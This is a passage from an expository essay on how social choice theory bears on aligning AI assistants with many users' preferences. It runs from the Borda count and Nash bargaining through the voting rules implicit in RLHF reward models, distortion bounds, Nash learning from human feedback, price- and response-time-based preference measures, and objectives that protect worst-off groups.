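Pearce's argument shows that the observer needs the other options, but not that counting places is a good way to use them. Suppose we add four plans to the kindergarten example in which nobody dies and every child gets 900, 800, 700 or 600 toys. The fifth child ranks all of these above X, while the other four rank them below Y. Y now beats X by 21 Borda points to 20. But if we add one more plan, in which the fifth child dies and the others get 1,000 toys and a sticker, X beats Y by 24 points to 22. In a passage Pearce quotes, Sen had warned that many options can fall within a small interval while a large interval may contain none. The number of places between two options is therefore weak evidence of how much the difference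 matters, and whoever writes the list can change that number.

### Multiplying gains

A developer who wants to use the strength of each person's preferences without comparing the lengths of their scales could use a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining in 1950. The rule measures each person's gain over a fallback outcome, which is what happens if they reach no agreement, and multiplies the gains. As with the products in the earlier example, rescaling one person's utilities doesn't change the ranking of outcomes.

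Suppose we use each person's worst answer as their fallback. With the original utilities, frank scores 30 × 0 × 0 = 0, gentle 10 × 6 × 4 = 240, and refer 0 × 10 × 10 = 0, so the rule selects gentle. But it would select gentle however little people liked it, as long as everyone preferred it to their worst answer, because any answer that leaves someone at their fallback scores zero.

If lotteries count as options, the rule ranks a lottery with a one-third chance of "frank" and a two-thirds chance of "refer" above all three answers. It therefore conflicts with Harsanyi's assumption that the combined ranking maximises expected utility, as Peitler and Schlag also point out.

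The result depends heavily on the fallback. The next table puts everyone's original utilities on a 0-to-1 scale and varies how far the fallback is below each person's worst answer.

| Priya's fallback | Tom's and Wei's fallback | Frank | Gentle | Refer to a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At her worst answer | At their worst answer | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1 below | 1 below | 2 | 2.99 | 4 |
| 0.1 below | 1 below | 1.1 | 0.97 | 0.4 |

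In the third case, Priya might have a friend who is a nurse, so having no assistant would be only slightly worse for her than a referral. Tom and Wei would have to search the internet alone, which they would hate. Priya has the least to lose if they fail to agree, so she gets her way. That may be how three people would realistically bargain, but it is a poor reason to favour the patient who needs the assistant least.

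*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) uses the rule to measure how much a group loses when everyone acts in their own interest. Its fallback is an outcome in which nobody gets any resources. Its version of the rule raises each person's gain to an exponent, which can represent that person's importance or bargaining power. A developer who gives everyone the same exponent is therefore also choosing how much each person should count.

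### Whether these rules compare people after all

According to the view that Baccelli attributes to most current social choice theorists, there are two ways around Arrow's theorem. We can compare people's welfare, or we can give up independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Borda count gives up independence, so it seems to show that comparisons aren't necessary. Baccelli disagrees, and the argument has four main steps:

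1. Some facts about a person stay the same however we write their utilities. If only the order of the utilities matters, the number of options below a given option is such a fact. If the utilities come from gambles, so is how far an option lies between the person's worst and best.
2. A rule can compare these facts between people even if it can't compare the utilities themselves.
3. Independence stops a rule from using these facts, because finding someone's rank for the gentle answer means looking at the other options. Giving up independence makes them available.
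4. Having these facts isn't enough. If we could stretch each person's rank scores separately without affecting the result, Arrow's theorem would apply again. The rule has to treat the scores as comparable.

In the diagnosis example, Priya's Borda scores for frank, gentle and refer are 2, 1 and 0. If we triple her scores and leave Tom's and Wei's alone, the totals become 6, 5 and 4, so the frank answer wins. The Borda count selects the referral only because one place in Priya's ranking counts as much as one place in Tom's or Wei's. Relative utilitarianism makes a similar assumption when it treats a tenth of the distance from a person's worst option to their best as equal for everyone, as does Nash's rule when it treats equal proportional gains over the fallback as equal for everyone.

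Baccelli concludes that every acceptable rule compares either people's welfare or some other information about them. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had already considered a similar claim and found it unimpressive, since "even the choice of a dictator must rely on the comparison of something". Baccelli replies that choosing a dictator compares only names, whereas these rules compare something about people's preferences. The reply works because Baccelli's argument explains why giving up independence helps, which Fleurbaey and Hammond's remark doesn't.

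Baccelli's argument applies to rules that always produce a complete and transitive ranking. Majority voting doesn't always do so, which lets it satisfy independence using only who prefers what. But it still gives each person's preference the same weight, as do maximal lotteries. Brandl and colleagues note that a maximal lottery maximises a total score. Each person adds 1 to that score when they prefer the option drawn from the lottery to a rival option, and subtracts 1 when they prefer the rival.

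The more important limit is that the Borda count doesn't require any claim about how well off people are or how much they gain. Robbins denied that anyone could test such claims, but he had no reason to deny that two people rank the same option second. So it is a stretch to say that voting compares people in the sense economists have argued about since the 1930s, and Baccelli accepts that ranks aren't welfare.

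But Baccelli is right that any rule that produces a complete ranking and has no dictator must use some exchange rate between people. The developer has to justify that rate. If the developer counts places equally because equal gaps in rank indicate equal strength of feeling, the developer is still making a claim about welfare, and the kindergarten example shows that this claim can be badly wrong.

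### Equal votes as equal standing

A better justification for giving each person one vote is that nobody's wishes have more authority than anyone else's. This makes no claim about how strongly people feel. If Tom and Wei outvote Priya, the result doesn't show that they care more than she does. She had the same say as each of them, and she can accept losing even if she is sure that the answer matters more to her. Voters often accept losing an election without believing that the other side cared more about winning.

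Relying on rankings alone has advantages over trying to measure welfare. Nobody has to prove how strongly they feel, so people who are good at expressing distress gain nothing by it. And nobody could use a theory like Edgeworth's, that some groups have a greater capacity for pleasure than others, to take votes away from anyone.

Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, considers voting natural for elections, referendums and committee decisions but unsuitable for judging social welfare. People who don't vote have no direct influence on the result, although their interests still matter. Votes also provide no direct way to compare people's well-being. Someone who defends voting because it gives people equal standing can accept this second limitation, because they aren't trying to measure welfare. But a developer who relies on this defence can't then claim that the winning answer does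 users the most good.

Equal standing also doesn't determine which voting rule to use. For the 100 users in the cycle, the Borda count selects gentle, the maximal lottery selects frank half the time, and letting a randomly chosen user decide gives a third result. All three methods treat users alike, so choosing between them requires other reasons. A developer who worries about people adding near-duplicate answers has a reason to prefer maximal lotteries. One who thinks a permanent minority should sometimes get its way might let a random user decide, which would give Priya a one-in-three chance of the frank answer in the original example.

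The kindergarten example is the hardest case for this defence, because few people would let the five children vote on whether the fifth gets treatment. A defender could say that a sick child has a right to treatment whatever the others want, so it should never go to a vote. This reply is plausible and doesn't require comparing the children's welfare, but it does require knowing what the plans involve, and the children's rankings of X and Y contain no information about illness or rights. The assistant's developer would likewise have to decide whether a majority of users may choose how everyone hears a prognosis, or whether a user who asks for their own prognosis has a right to hear it.

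## How training on pairwise choices already compares people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a language model, turns many annotators' choices between pairs of answers into a single objective. Developers who use it are already applying a voting rule, often without having chosen one. Anyone who treats that objective as a measure of how well the system serves people is also comparing those people's welfare.

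### From choices to a trained system

RLHF collects annotators' choices, fits a reward model to them, and trains the language model to score highly on that reward model. Large datasets often leave out who made which choice, or contain only a few choices from each person.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual design of a reward model, which is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number. The Bradley-Terry model links these numbers to choices:

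P(A chosen over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r(A) is the score of answer A. If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that annotators will split evenly. A lead of 1 gives the better answer 73 percent of choices, a lead of 2 gives it 88 percent and a lead of 3 gives it 95 percent. Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, the developer minimises the sum, over all recorded choices, of

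log(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))).

The third step includes a penalty for moving the language model too far from its original behaviour. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result of this step, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(c × r), where r is the answer's score and c is larger when the penalty is weaker. If c is 10 and one answer's score is 0.3 higher than another's, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 20. So a small mistake in the scores can greatly change the system's behaviour.

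### Steadiness of choice as a unit

When one person makes all the choices, the formula is easy to interpret. Priya has a utility for each answer, but she misjudges each one by a random amount whenever she compares them, so she sometimes picks the answer she likes less. The bigger the difference in utility, the less often this happens. For annotator i,

P(i chooses A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−bᵢ × (uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B))),

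where uᵢ is the annotator's utility and bᵢ is a positive number that measures consistency. Researchers usually call bᵢ the inverse temperature.

Choices depend only on a person's consistency, bᵢ, multiplied by the difference in utility between the options, so no number of choices is enough to work out either one separately. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example in which someone labels a pair correctly 90 percent of the time. Halving either that person's consistency or the difference in utility lowers the figure to 75 percent.

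Suppose Priya chooses the frank answer over the gentle one 90 percent of the time, and Tom chooses the gentle one 75 percent of the time. If they are equally consistent, Priya has twice as much at stake. If she is twice as consistent, they have the same amount at stake. If she is six times as consistent, Tom has three times as much at stake. All three explanations fit the choices perfectly.

The usual solution is to assume that everybody has the same b. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, list this as a formal assumption. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) lets annotators have different utilities but gives their errors the same spread. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* omits b from the formula, which sets it to 1 for everyone. It then takes a weighted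 sum of people's utilities, citing Harsanyi's theorem. The theorem supports adding utilities up but doesn't supply a unit for them. Here the unit comes from people's errors, since one unit of utility is the difference that makes a person choose the better answer 73 percent of the time.

This unit resembles Edgeworth's just noticeable improvement and has a similar weakness. Within one person, steadier choices probably indicate stronger preferences, but between people they could also indicate more patience, more practice or a better grasp of the language. If Tom is tired when he answers, his choices become noisier, and the assumption makes his stakes look smaller than they are.

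Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices alone can't reveal a population's average preference when b is unknown. They propose recording how long people take to choose, and argue that this measure of intensity provides the comparability that Arrow's framework lacks. But their method makes people comparable only by assuming that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, which amounts to assuming a common b.

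### Between adding utilities and counting heads

Even with a common b, standard training pools people's choices rather than adding up their utilities, and the effect of pooling depends on how noisy the choices are. Suppose the original numbers are real and comparable, so that Priya values the frank answer 30 points more than the referral, while Tom and Wei each value it 10 points less. The table shows how often they would choose the frank answer over the referral.

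| Consistency per point | Priya | Tom and Wei, each | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 57.4% | 47.5% | 50.8% |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 26.9% | 49.7% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 33.3% |

The frank answer wins if the three people choose very noisily, as it does when we add up utilities, but the referral wins if they choose consistently, as it does in a majority vote. When people choose noisily, their probability of choosing either answer stays near 50 percent, where the Bradley-Terry curve is almost a straight line, so each point of utility changes that probability by about the same amount. When they choose consistently, the probabilities are further out, where the curve flattens because nobody can choose an answer more than 100 percent of the time. Priya's 30 points then count for hardly more than 10 would.

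Differences in consistency also affect the result. If all three people have a consistency of 0.05, the frank answer gets 52 percent of their choices. If Tom and Wei become twice as consistent and Priya doesn't, the frank answer's share falls to 45 percent and the referral wins, although nobody's welfare has changed.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

Suppose a prompt has more than two possible answers and, as an ideal case, the developer has unlimited comparisons for that prompt and the reward model can give each answer any score. The fitted scores then rank the answers by Borda count, the share of comparisons an answer would win against a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation behind this result to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament players.

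The proof has two steps:

1. At the best fit, each answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. If the model predicted too few wins for an answer, raising that answer's score would improve the fit. If it predicted too many, lowering the score would.
2. Against the same set of opponents, a higher score always means a higher predicted share of wins. An answer that actually wins more often must therefore have a higher score.

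The earlier example of five people illustrates the rule. Three of them rank the answers refer, gentle, frank, and two rank them gentle, frank, refer. Suppose each person always chooses according to their ranking and the developer compares every pair equally often. Gentle wins 70 percent of its comparisons, refer 60 percent and frank 20 percent. If we set frank's score to 0, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for gentle and 1.24 for refer. The reward model therefore predicts that gentle will beat refer 58 percent of the time, but gentle wins only 40 percent. No set of scores can match the results for all three pairs.

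Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. The Borda count favours answers most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Critics complain that it rewards blandness. In this example it overrules a three-to-two majority, which might be right if the minority cares more. But the reward model can't take that into account, because these five people would make the same choices whether they cared a little or a lot.

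Developers sometimes ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the minority's choices as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, under which the reward model ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. In the example, refer beats both of the other answers, so the assistant's preferred way of answering changes from gentle to refer.

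The result also depends on which answers the developer compares. Gentle leads because it easily beats frank. If the developer draws both answers in each pair at random from a collection, the reward model puts gentle first only when frank answers make up more than a fifth of that collection. Otherwise refer comes first, even though the five people's preferences are the same. If a language model wrote the collection, it might well have produced many versions of one answer and few of another.

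Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates. Each answer's weight depends on how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the collection. This keeps the scores stable when someone adds a paraphrase, but the developer has to decide how to measure the distance between answers, which determines, for example, whether a gentle answer with a survival figure is closer to the gentle answer or to the frank one.

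Real reward models can't score each answer independently, because the same parameters produce all the scores. This can violate even the Pareto principle. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem showing that a reward model that scores answers by adding up weighted features can rank two answers the wrong way round even when every annotator prefers the same one. Fitting the model minimizes total error across all the comparisons, so it can get a unanimous one wrong in order to match others that affect the total more. The Borda result therefore describes the method's target, and an actual reward model may do worse.

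### Different populations, same choices

Knowing the voting rule doesn't tell a developer how much welfare the winner produces. Suppose we grant that everyone has the same consistency and set b to 1. A developer is considering a new answer to replace an old one. For 60 percent of users the new answer is better by 3 units, and for 40 percent it is worse by 10. The first group chooses it 95 percent of the time and the second almost never, so it wins

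0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.00005 = 57 percent

of comparisons. But the average change in utility is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2.

Now suppose the new answer is better for everyone by 0.29 units. Each user then chooses it 57 percent of the time, so it again wins 57 percent of comparisons. The new answer does serious harm in the first population and helps everyone slightly in the second. If each user makes a single anonymous choice, the developer will see the same data in both cases, however many users take part.

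Again, this happens because the curve flattens. If the unhappy 40 percent lost 3 units each instead of 10, the average change would rise from −2.2 to +0.6, but the new answer's share of wins would rise only from 57 to 59 percent. Halpern and colleagues note that this problem arises for any curve that isn't a straight line. The problem would be easier to solve if the developer knew which choices came from the same person. In the first population, one user would choose the new answer nearly every time and another would nearly always reject it, while in the second, each user would sometimes choose it and sometimes reject it.

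### How much welfare can be lost

If choices don't determine average welfare, a system trained on them could fall short of the best achievable average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how far short using distortion, a concept from voting theory. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for whichever population makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average, and a distortion of 2 means users might get only half the average utility they could have had.

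In their model, every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and users choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula with the same consistency, β. If a user comparing the best possible answer with the worst possible one picks the worst 1 percent of the time, β is the natural logarithm of 99, or about 4.6.

Some loss is unavoidable. If each user makes only one choice, no method can guarantee a distortion below

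D = (β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. With β at 4.6, D is 2.34.

The proof constructs a population whose choices contain no useful information. Suppose 18.7 percent of users have a utility of 1 for one special answer and 0 for all the others. The remaining 81.3 percent have a utility of 0 for the special answer and 0.1 for each of the others. The minority chooses the special answer 99 percent of the time and the majority chooses it 39 percent of the time, for an average of 50 percent. Everyone is indifferent between the other answers, so those pairs are ties too. All the data therefore look like coin flips, and no method can find the special answer except by luck. Yet its average utility is 0.187, 2.3 times the 0.081 of the others. Shrinking the majority's 0.1 toward 0, while adjusting the group sizes to keep the ties, raises the ratio to 2.34.

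Gölz and colleagues proved that standard training without the penalty for changing the model's behaviour has a distortion of at most D squared, which is 5.5 in this example. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowered this limit to twice D, or 4.7, and proved the same limit for the Copeland rule. Neither limit can be lowered much further when β is large, because both rules have a distortion of at least about β in some populations. So keeping only the majority's labels instead of all the annotators' labels makes little difference to the worst-case distortion, even though it can change which answer wins.

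Letting a randomly chosen user decide does far worse. Alipour and Goyal show that its distortion grows in proportion to the number of possible answers. Suppose there are 1,000 answers, and everyone has a tiny positive utility for the same one and 0 for the rest. People's errors then outweigh their preferences, so each person's top choice is almost random and the good answer is chosen about once in a thousand draws. The Borda count finds it by pooling many people's slight preferences. This is an advantage of pooling, although hardly anyone would notice the loss from choosing a random user here, because the good answer is barely better than the others.

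### When the comparisons don't match the model

The penalty in the third step of training can make the loss much larger. Suppose 99 percent of the answers in the comparison data refer people to a doctor, perhaps because a more cautious model wrote them. The model in training almost never does this, and the penalty stops it from learning to, so it can only shift between frank and gentle answers.

| | Frank | Gentle | Refer to a doctor |
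|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 96% of users | 0 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Utility for 4% of users | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| Wins against the referral | 4.9% | 4.6% | |

Because nearly every comparison involves a referral, the scores for frank and gentle depend almost entirely on how often each beats the referral. Both usually lose, but frank loses slightly less often because of the 4 percent who love it, so it gets the higher score. Training then moves the model towards frank answers, although gentle ones would give users five times as much utility on average. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss of utility in cases like this can grow exponentially with β. If the developer also chooses which answers to pair together, instead of drawing each one independently, the loss has no upper limit.

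In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues give a more favourable account of the standard method. (Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) They study a version that caps the reward model's scores, and attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and those the original model tends to give. In one typical setting, distortion grows roughly in proportion to β times a measure of this mismatch. When the two sets of answers match, it grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

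Developers can use this result in practice, because they can control the mismatch by collecting comparisons between answers from the model they are about to train. The result also makes the exponential bound a weaker reason to abandon RLHF for groups that disagree. But the unavoidable loss remains, and because the result concerns the worst case, developers can't use it to work out how much welfare a particular system is losing.

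### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns to predict how often people would prefer one answer to another, without giving each answer a score. It then trains a system whose answers people would prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any rival system that stays equally close to the original model. Training compares the system's answers with those of other versions of itself. Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, the result is a maximal lottery.

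Gölz and colleagues prove that this method's distortion is never more than D, the lowest limit that any method can guarantee. This holds for any penalty, whichever answers the developer compares. In the example with too many referrals, the method would use people's direct choices between frank and gentle, and 70 percent of those favour gentle.

In the proof, D is the ratio of two slopes of the curve that relates a difference in utility to the chance of winning a comparison. The curve is steepest at a 50 percent chance, where its slope is β/4. Its average slope over the whole range of differences, from 0 to 1, is lower. With β at 4.6, the slopes are 1.15 and 0.49, and their ratio is 2.34, so pooled choices can understate a strong preference, relative to a weak one, by a factor of at most 2.34. The trained system wins at least half its comparisons with the system that has the highest average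 utility. Its own average is therefore at least 1/2.34 of the highest, since a larger gap would make it lose more than half. The proof for the Borda count compares the winner with the best answer only indirectly, through how each does against everything else, so the understatement can occur twice.

A system can do well on average but badly for some groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth extend Nash learning to a system that knows which groups a user belongs to and can answer accordingly. Every group gets the same guarantee, measured against the best single policy for that group, even when groups overlap. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated choice from each person for training. The worst-off group's distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. Both are far below the theoretical limits, which suggests that the worst case may be rare,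 though choosing among four coffees is a much easier problem than giving medical advice. They also used the ratings themselves to measure welfare, which assumes that a point on the scale means the same to everyone.

### What the guarantees assume

All these theorems measure a method against the highest achievable average utility, and an average across people is meaningful only if their utilities share a unit. Gölz and colleagues assume a shared unit by giving everyone's utilities the same range, from 0 to 1, and the same β. They don't stretch each person's utilities to fill that range, as zero-one normalisation would, so the model treats someone whose utilities run from 0 to 1 as having ten times as much at stake as someone whose utilities run from 0.4 to 0.5. Nobody's stakes can exceed 1, so a utility monster can't exist in this model.

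Distortion is a ratio, so it also needs a meaningful zero point. In the example with the special answer, the averages were 0.187 and 0.081. If everyone were better off by 1 whichever answer they got, the averages would be 1.187 and 1.081. The ratio would fall from 2.3 to 1.1, even though nobody's gains or losses from the choice would change. Distortion therefore requires ratio-scale comparability, which is more than a utilitarian needs to rank the answers.

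If people are not equally consistent, the theorems still hold when we replace each person's utility with bᵢ × uᵢ, rescaled to fit between 0 and 1, because choices depend only on that product. But the guarantee then applies to a weighted average in which more consistent people count for more. If the most consistent user is four times as consistent as the least consistent one, a guarantee of 2.34 for the weighted average ensures only 4 × 2.34, or about 9.4, for the true average. The developer can't tell from the choices whether the factor is four or one.

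The theorems therefore show how much welfare a developer might lose by seeing only people's choices, but only if steadiness of choice measures everyone's welfare in the same unit. A developer who accepts that assumption has good reason to match the comparison data to the model, or to use Nash learning. Without it, the developer could still defend either method as a way of giving each annotator a vote, but would then have to explain why the right way to count the votes is the Borda count, whose result depends on which answers someone happened to collect.

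## Asking people how strongly they prefer

If choices don't show how much an answer matters to someone, a developer could ask. Annotators could name a price for the better answer, rate each answer, or say that one is much better than the other. How long they take to choose may also indicate how strongly they prefer an answer.

### Putting a price on a better answer

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that rankings of answers to individual prompts can't identify the best language model, even for one person. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts. One gives the better answer to a medical question, and the other gives the better recipe. A developer who cares mostly about medical accuracy prefers the first model, and one who cares mostly about recipes prefers the second. But both developers rank the answers to each prompt identically. A training method that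 uses only those rankings must choose the same model for both developers, and will be wrong for one of them.

This resembles the conflict between Priya and Tom, with prompts in place of people. But one person can compare across prompts, for example by saying which of two errors they would rather fix. So the theorem shows that a developer needs more than rankings of single answers, but not that the extra information must be a number. Whitfill and Slocum chose money because it is familiar and has a meaningful scale.

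Five hired annotators gave more than 25,000 judgments. For each pair of answers, they chose the better one and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. The payments were hypothetical. One annotator was willing to pay 6.34 for a list of data structures instead of an error code, while the price given in another judgment was only 0.13 for a more formal explanation of "nuclear family". Choosing an answer and naming a price took about 6 to 10 percent longer than just choosing.

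Training then fits the scores so that the gap between two answers matches the price, by minimising the sum of

(r(better) − r(worse) − price)².

Whitfill and Slocum compared this method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model. On new pairs, their method predicted people's prices with 56 percent less squared error than DPO. It had an advantage because DPO was not trained on prices, but it could not have predicted new prices if the old ones had been pure noise.

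Another experiment tested more directly whether prices capture the trade-offs people make. Annotators priced the differences between two models on three prompts and also said which model they preferred overall. The price-based method favoured the preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92 and 33 percent. Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so the true gap may be smaller.

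Full training gave more mixed results. With preferences simulated by an existing reward model, using the size of each preference made the average reward 50 percent higher than with DPO. The table shows the results with real prices.

| Measure | DPO | Training on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Favours the preferred answer when the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
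| Favours the preferred answer when the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a test of chatbot answers | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on prices lowered accuracy on style and raised it on the differences that people valued more. But both methods were close to chance overall, and the model was small. The gain in the first row also varied from zero to 15 percentage points, depending on how strongly training penalised departures from the original model.

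### Whose preference the prices measure

Whitfill and Slocum say that they are "not facing a social choice problem of aggregating preferences across people". They are trying to learn one preference, the developer's, and they use five annotators to measure it. They divide each annotator's prices by their standard deviation to correct for annotators who exaggerate every difference. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying the whole objective by a constant changes nothing. If the annotators are expressing their own preferences, the theorem doesn't apply, because using a different constant for each person can change which answer has the highest total.

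Prices also depend on wealth. Suppose the frank answer is worth 30 points more to Priya than the referral, and the referral is worth 10 points more to Tom than the frank answer. Tom is richer, so a dollar is worth half a point to him and 3 points to her. She would pay up to $10 and he up to $20. Going by price favours Tom, although he has a third as much at stake. The compensation test has the same fault. Whitfill and Slocum assume that a dollar always adds the same amount to utility, which is reasonable when one person prices small improvements, but not when comparing rich and poor people.

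Dividing each person's prices by their standard deviation removes anything that multiplies all of that person's prices by the same factor. If Priya's prices across many prompts have a standard deviation of $5 and Tom's have a standard deviation of $10, her $10 and his $20 both become 2. This removes the advantage Tom gets from his wealth, but it also removes the real difference in their stakes. Tom's prices would look the same if he were no richer than Priya but cared more about every answer. The rescaling is the equal-variance rule from earlier, and the developer needs a reason to adopt it, such as giving everyone equal influence.

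Some errors remain even after rescaling. The annotators priced different pairs, so one who happened to get many medical questions might have more widely spread prices, and the division would then shrink them too much. Assigning pairs at random would largely fix this. A harder problem is that nobody can pay more than they have. If a person's utility from money is the logarithm of their wealth m, they would pay

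m × (1 − e^−g)

for a gain of g. Rescaling removes m, but a gain of 1 still gets a price only 6.6 times as high as a gain of 0.1. This hardly matters for a recipe, but it could matter for a prognosis.

Prices can therefore show that how Tom hears a prognosis matters twice as much to him as some other choice. But to combine his prices with Priya's, the developer still has to choose a rule for matching their scales.

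### Ratings and response times

People use rating scales very differently. The 2026 paper *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* compared ratings with pairwise choices in judgments of aesthetic quality. Annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their share of extreme ratings (1 or 5) ranged from 10 to 81 percent. They agreed with the consensus ranking more closely when they made pairwise choices.

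These habits can affect training. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes earlier work that adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula for stated strength. One version gives stronger preferences more weight, and another requires a larger gap between the scores. If "much better" has a weight of 3 and "slightly better" a weight of 1, an annotator who always says "much better" has three times the influence of one who feels the same but always says "slightly better".

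Some answers may not measure a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators often have no genuine preference to report, and suggests judging the strength of a person's attitude by its consistency. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider people whose priorities conflict, such as someone asked whether a runaway trolley should spare their mother or 1,000 strangers. A person who has to choose may answer arbitrarily. In simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

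Flanigan and Si also point out that some priorities concern a system's behaviour as a whole. Someone who wants a system to treat different groups equally can't judge one answer without knowing how the system answers other people. Whitfill and Slocum's method can't represent this priority, because it calculates a model's value by adding up the values of its answers to separate prompts.

Response times can indicate how strongly people prefer an answer without asking them for a number. In the model that Echenique and colleagues use, a person gathers evidence about two answers until the evidence reaches a threshold. The larger the difference in utility, the faster the evidence builds up. Response times can therefore distinguish the two populations in the previous section that made the same choices. One had strong and opposing preferences, and in the other everyone slightly preferred the new answer.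 If everyone has the same threshold, people in the divided population would take less than half as long to choose, on average.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. Adding response times brought the estimate closer to the average preference than using choices alone. But the researchers calculated that average by fitting each person's choices separately and treating everyone as equally consistent, so the test couldn't show whether people share a threshold. They prove that if thresholds differ, the method's threshold estimate approaches the lowest one in the population, and they suggest estimating a separate threshold for each identifiable group. The model also assumes that the same difference in utility produces evidence equally fast in everyone, so someone who reads quickly could appear to have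 strong preferences.

### Two answers from the same person

Developers can also learn more from ordinary choices by recording which ones came from the same person. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) models a person's utility for an answer as a weighted sum of the answer's features, where each person has their own weights.

Suppose answers differ only in frankness and length. In one city, half the users want frank answers, half want gentle ones, and nobody cares about length. In another city, half want long answers, half want short ones, and nobody cares about frankness. Any single comparison splits both cities evenly, so one choice per person can't tell them apart. But suppose each person answers two questions:

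- Do you prefer a frank, short answer or a gentle, long one?
- Do you prefer a frank, long answer or a gentle, short one?

Half the users in the city that cares about frankness choose the frank answer both times, but nobody does in the city that cares about length. Someone there who likes long answers chooses the gentle answer to the first question and the frank answer to the second.

Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, as long as enough people take part and the developer can ask about every combination of features. One comparison per person is also enough if people say whether their preference is strong. Halpern and colleagues report a similar result when people choose the best of three answers, which reveals two comparisons at once.

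Ge and colleagues can still find the answer with the highest average utility from one ordinary comparison per person. This is compatible with the proof in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous choices, mainly because Ge and colleagues assume a common scale, on which the squares of each person's weights add up to 1. If Priya's true weights were three times as large as Tom's, the method would still count them equally. The scale again gives everyone's utilities the same variance, provided that answers vary equally in every direction, which depends on the choice of features. Asking whether a preference is strong also requires "strong" to mean the same thing to everyone.

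### Training for more than the average

Once developers know the distribution of preferences, they can train for objectives other than the average. In an example adapted from Halpern and colleagues, one answer gives Priya and Tom 2 points each, and another gives Priya 3 and Tom 1. Each cell of the table lists the equal answer's score first and the unequal answer's score second.

| Objective | Original numbers | Tom's numbers tripled | 3 added to Tom's numbers |
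|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4, 4 | 8, 6 | 7, 7 |
| Product | 4, 3 | 12, 9 | 10, 12 |
| Welfare of the worst-off person | 2, 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Average minus half the standard deviation | 2, 1.5 | 3, 3 | 2.75, 3.25 |

As before, the sum needs a common unit, the product needs a real zero for each person, and training for the worst-off person needs welfare levels that can be compared between people. The last objective, which penalises inequality and is a version of one used by Ge and colleagues, needs both comparable levels and a common unit.

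Some methods already train for the worst-off group. MaxMin-RLHF, for example, fits a separate reward model to each group and trains for the group with the lowest expected score. But a Bradley-Terry model predicts choices only from the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score for one group leaves its predictions unchanged. The addition can still change which group has the lowest expected score, so the developer has to decide where each group's zero lies.

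*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* sets each person's zero point at the welfare they would get from a system that chose between answers at random. One of its methods maximises total welfare while keeping everyone above a floor. This produces a weighted sum that gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor.

If the floor is zero, the length of a person's scale doesn't affect whether they are above it, so the guarantee doesn't require a common unit. The same is true of a rule that nobody may lose more than, say, a tenth of the most they could gain. But raising the floor as high as possible for everyone at once does require comparing people, because it amounts to training for the worst-off person.

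The paper tested these methods on preferences estimated from 2,387 people's choices between language model answers. Both maximising total welfare and standard RLHF left some people worse off than a random system would. Welfare floors could prevent this but somewhat lowered average welfare, and most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people.

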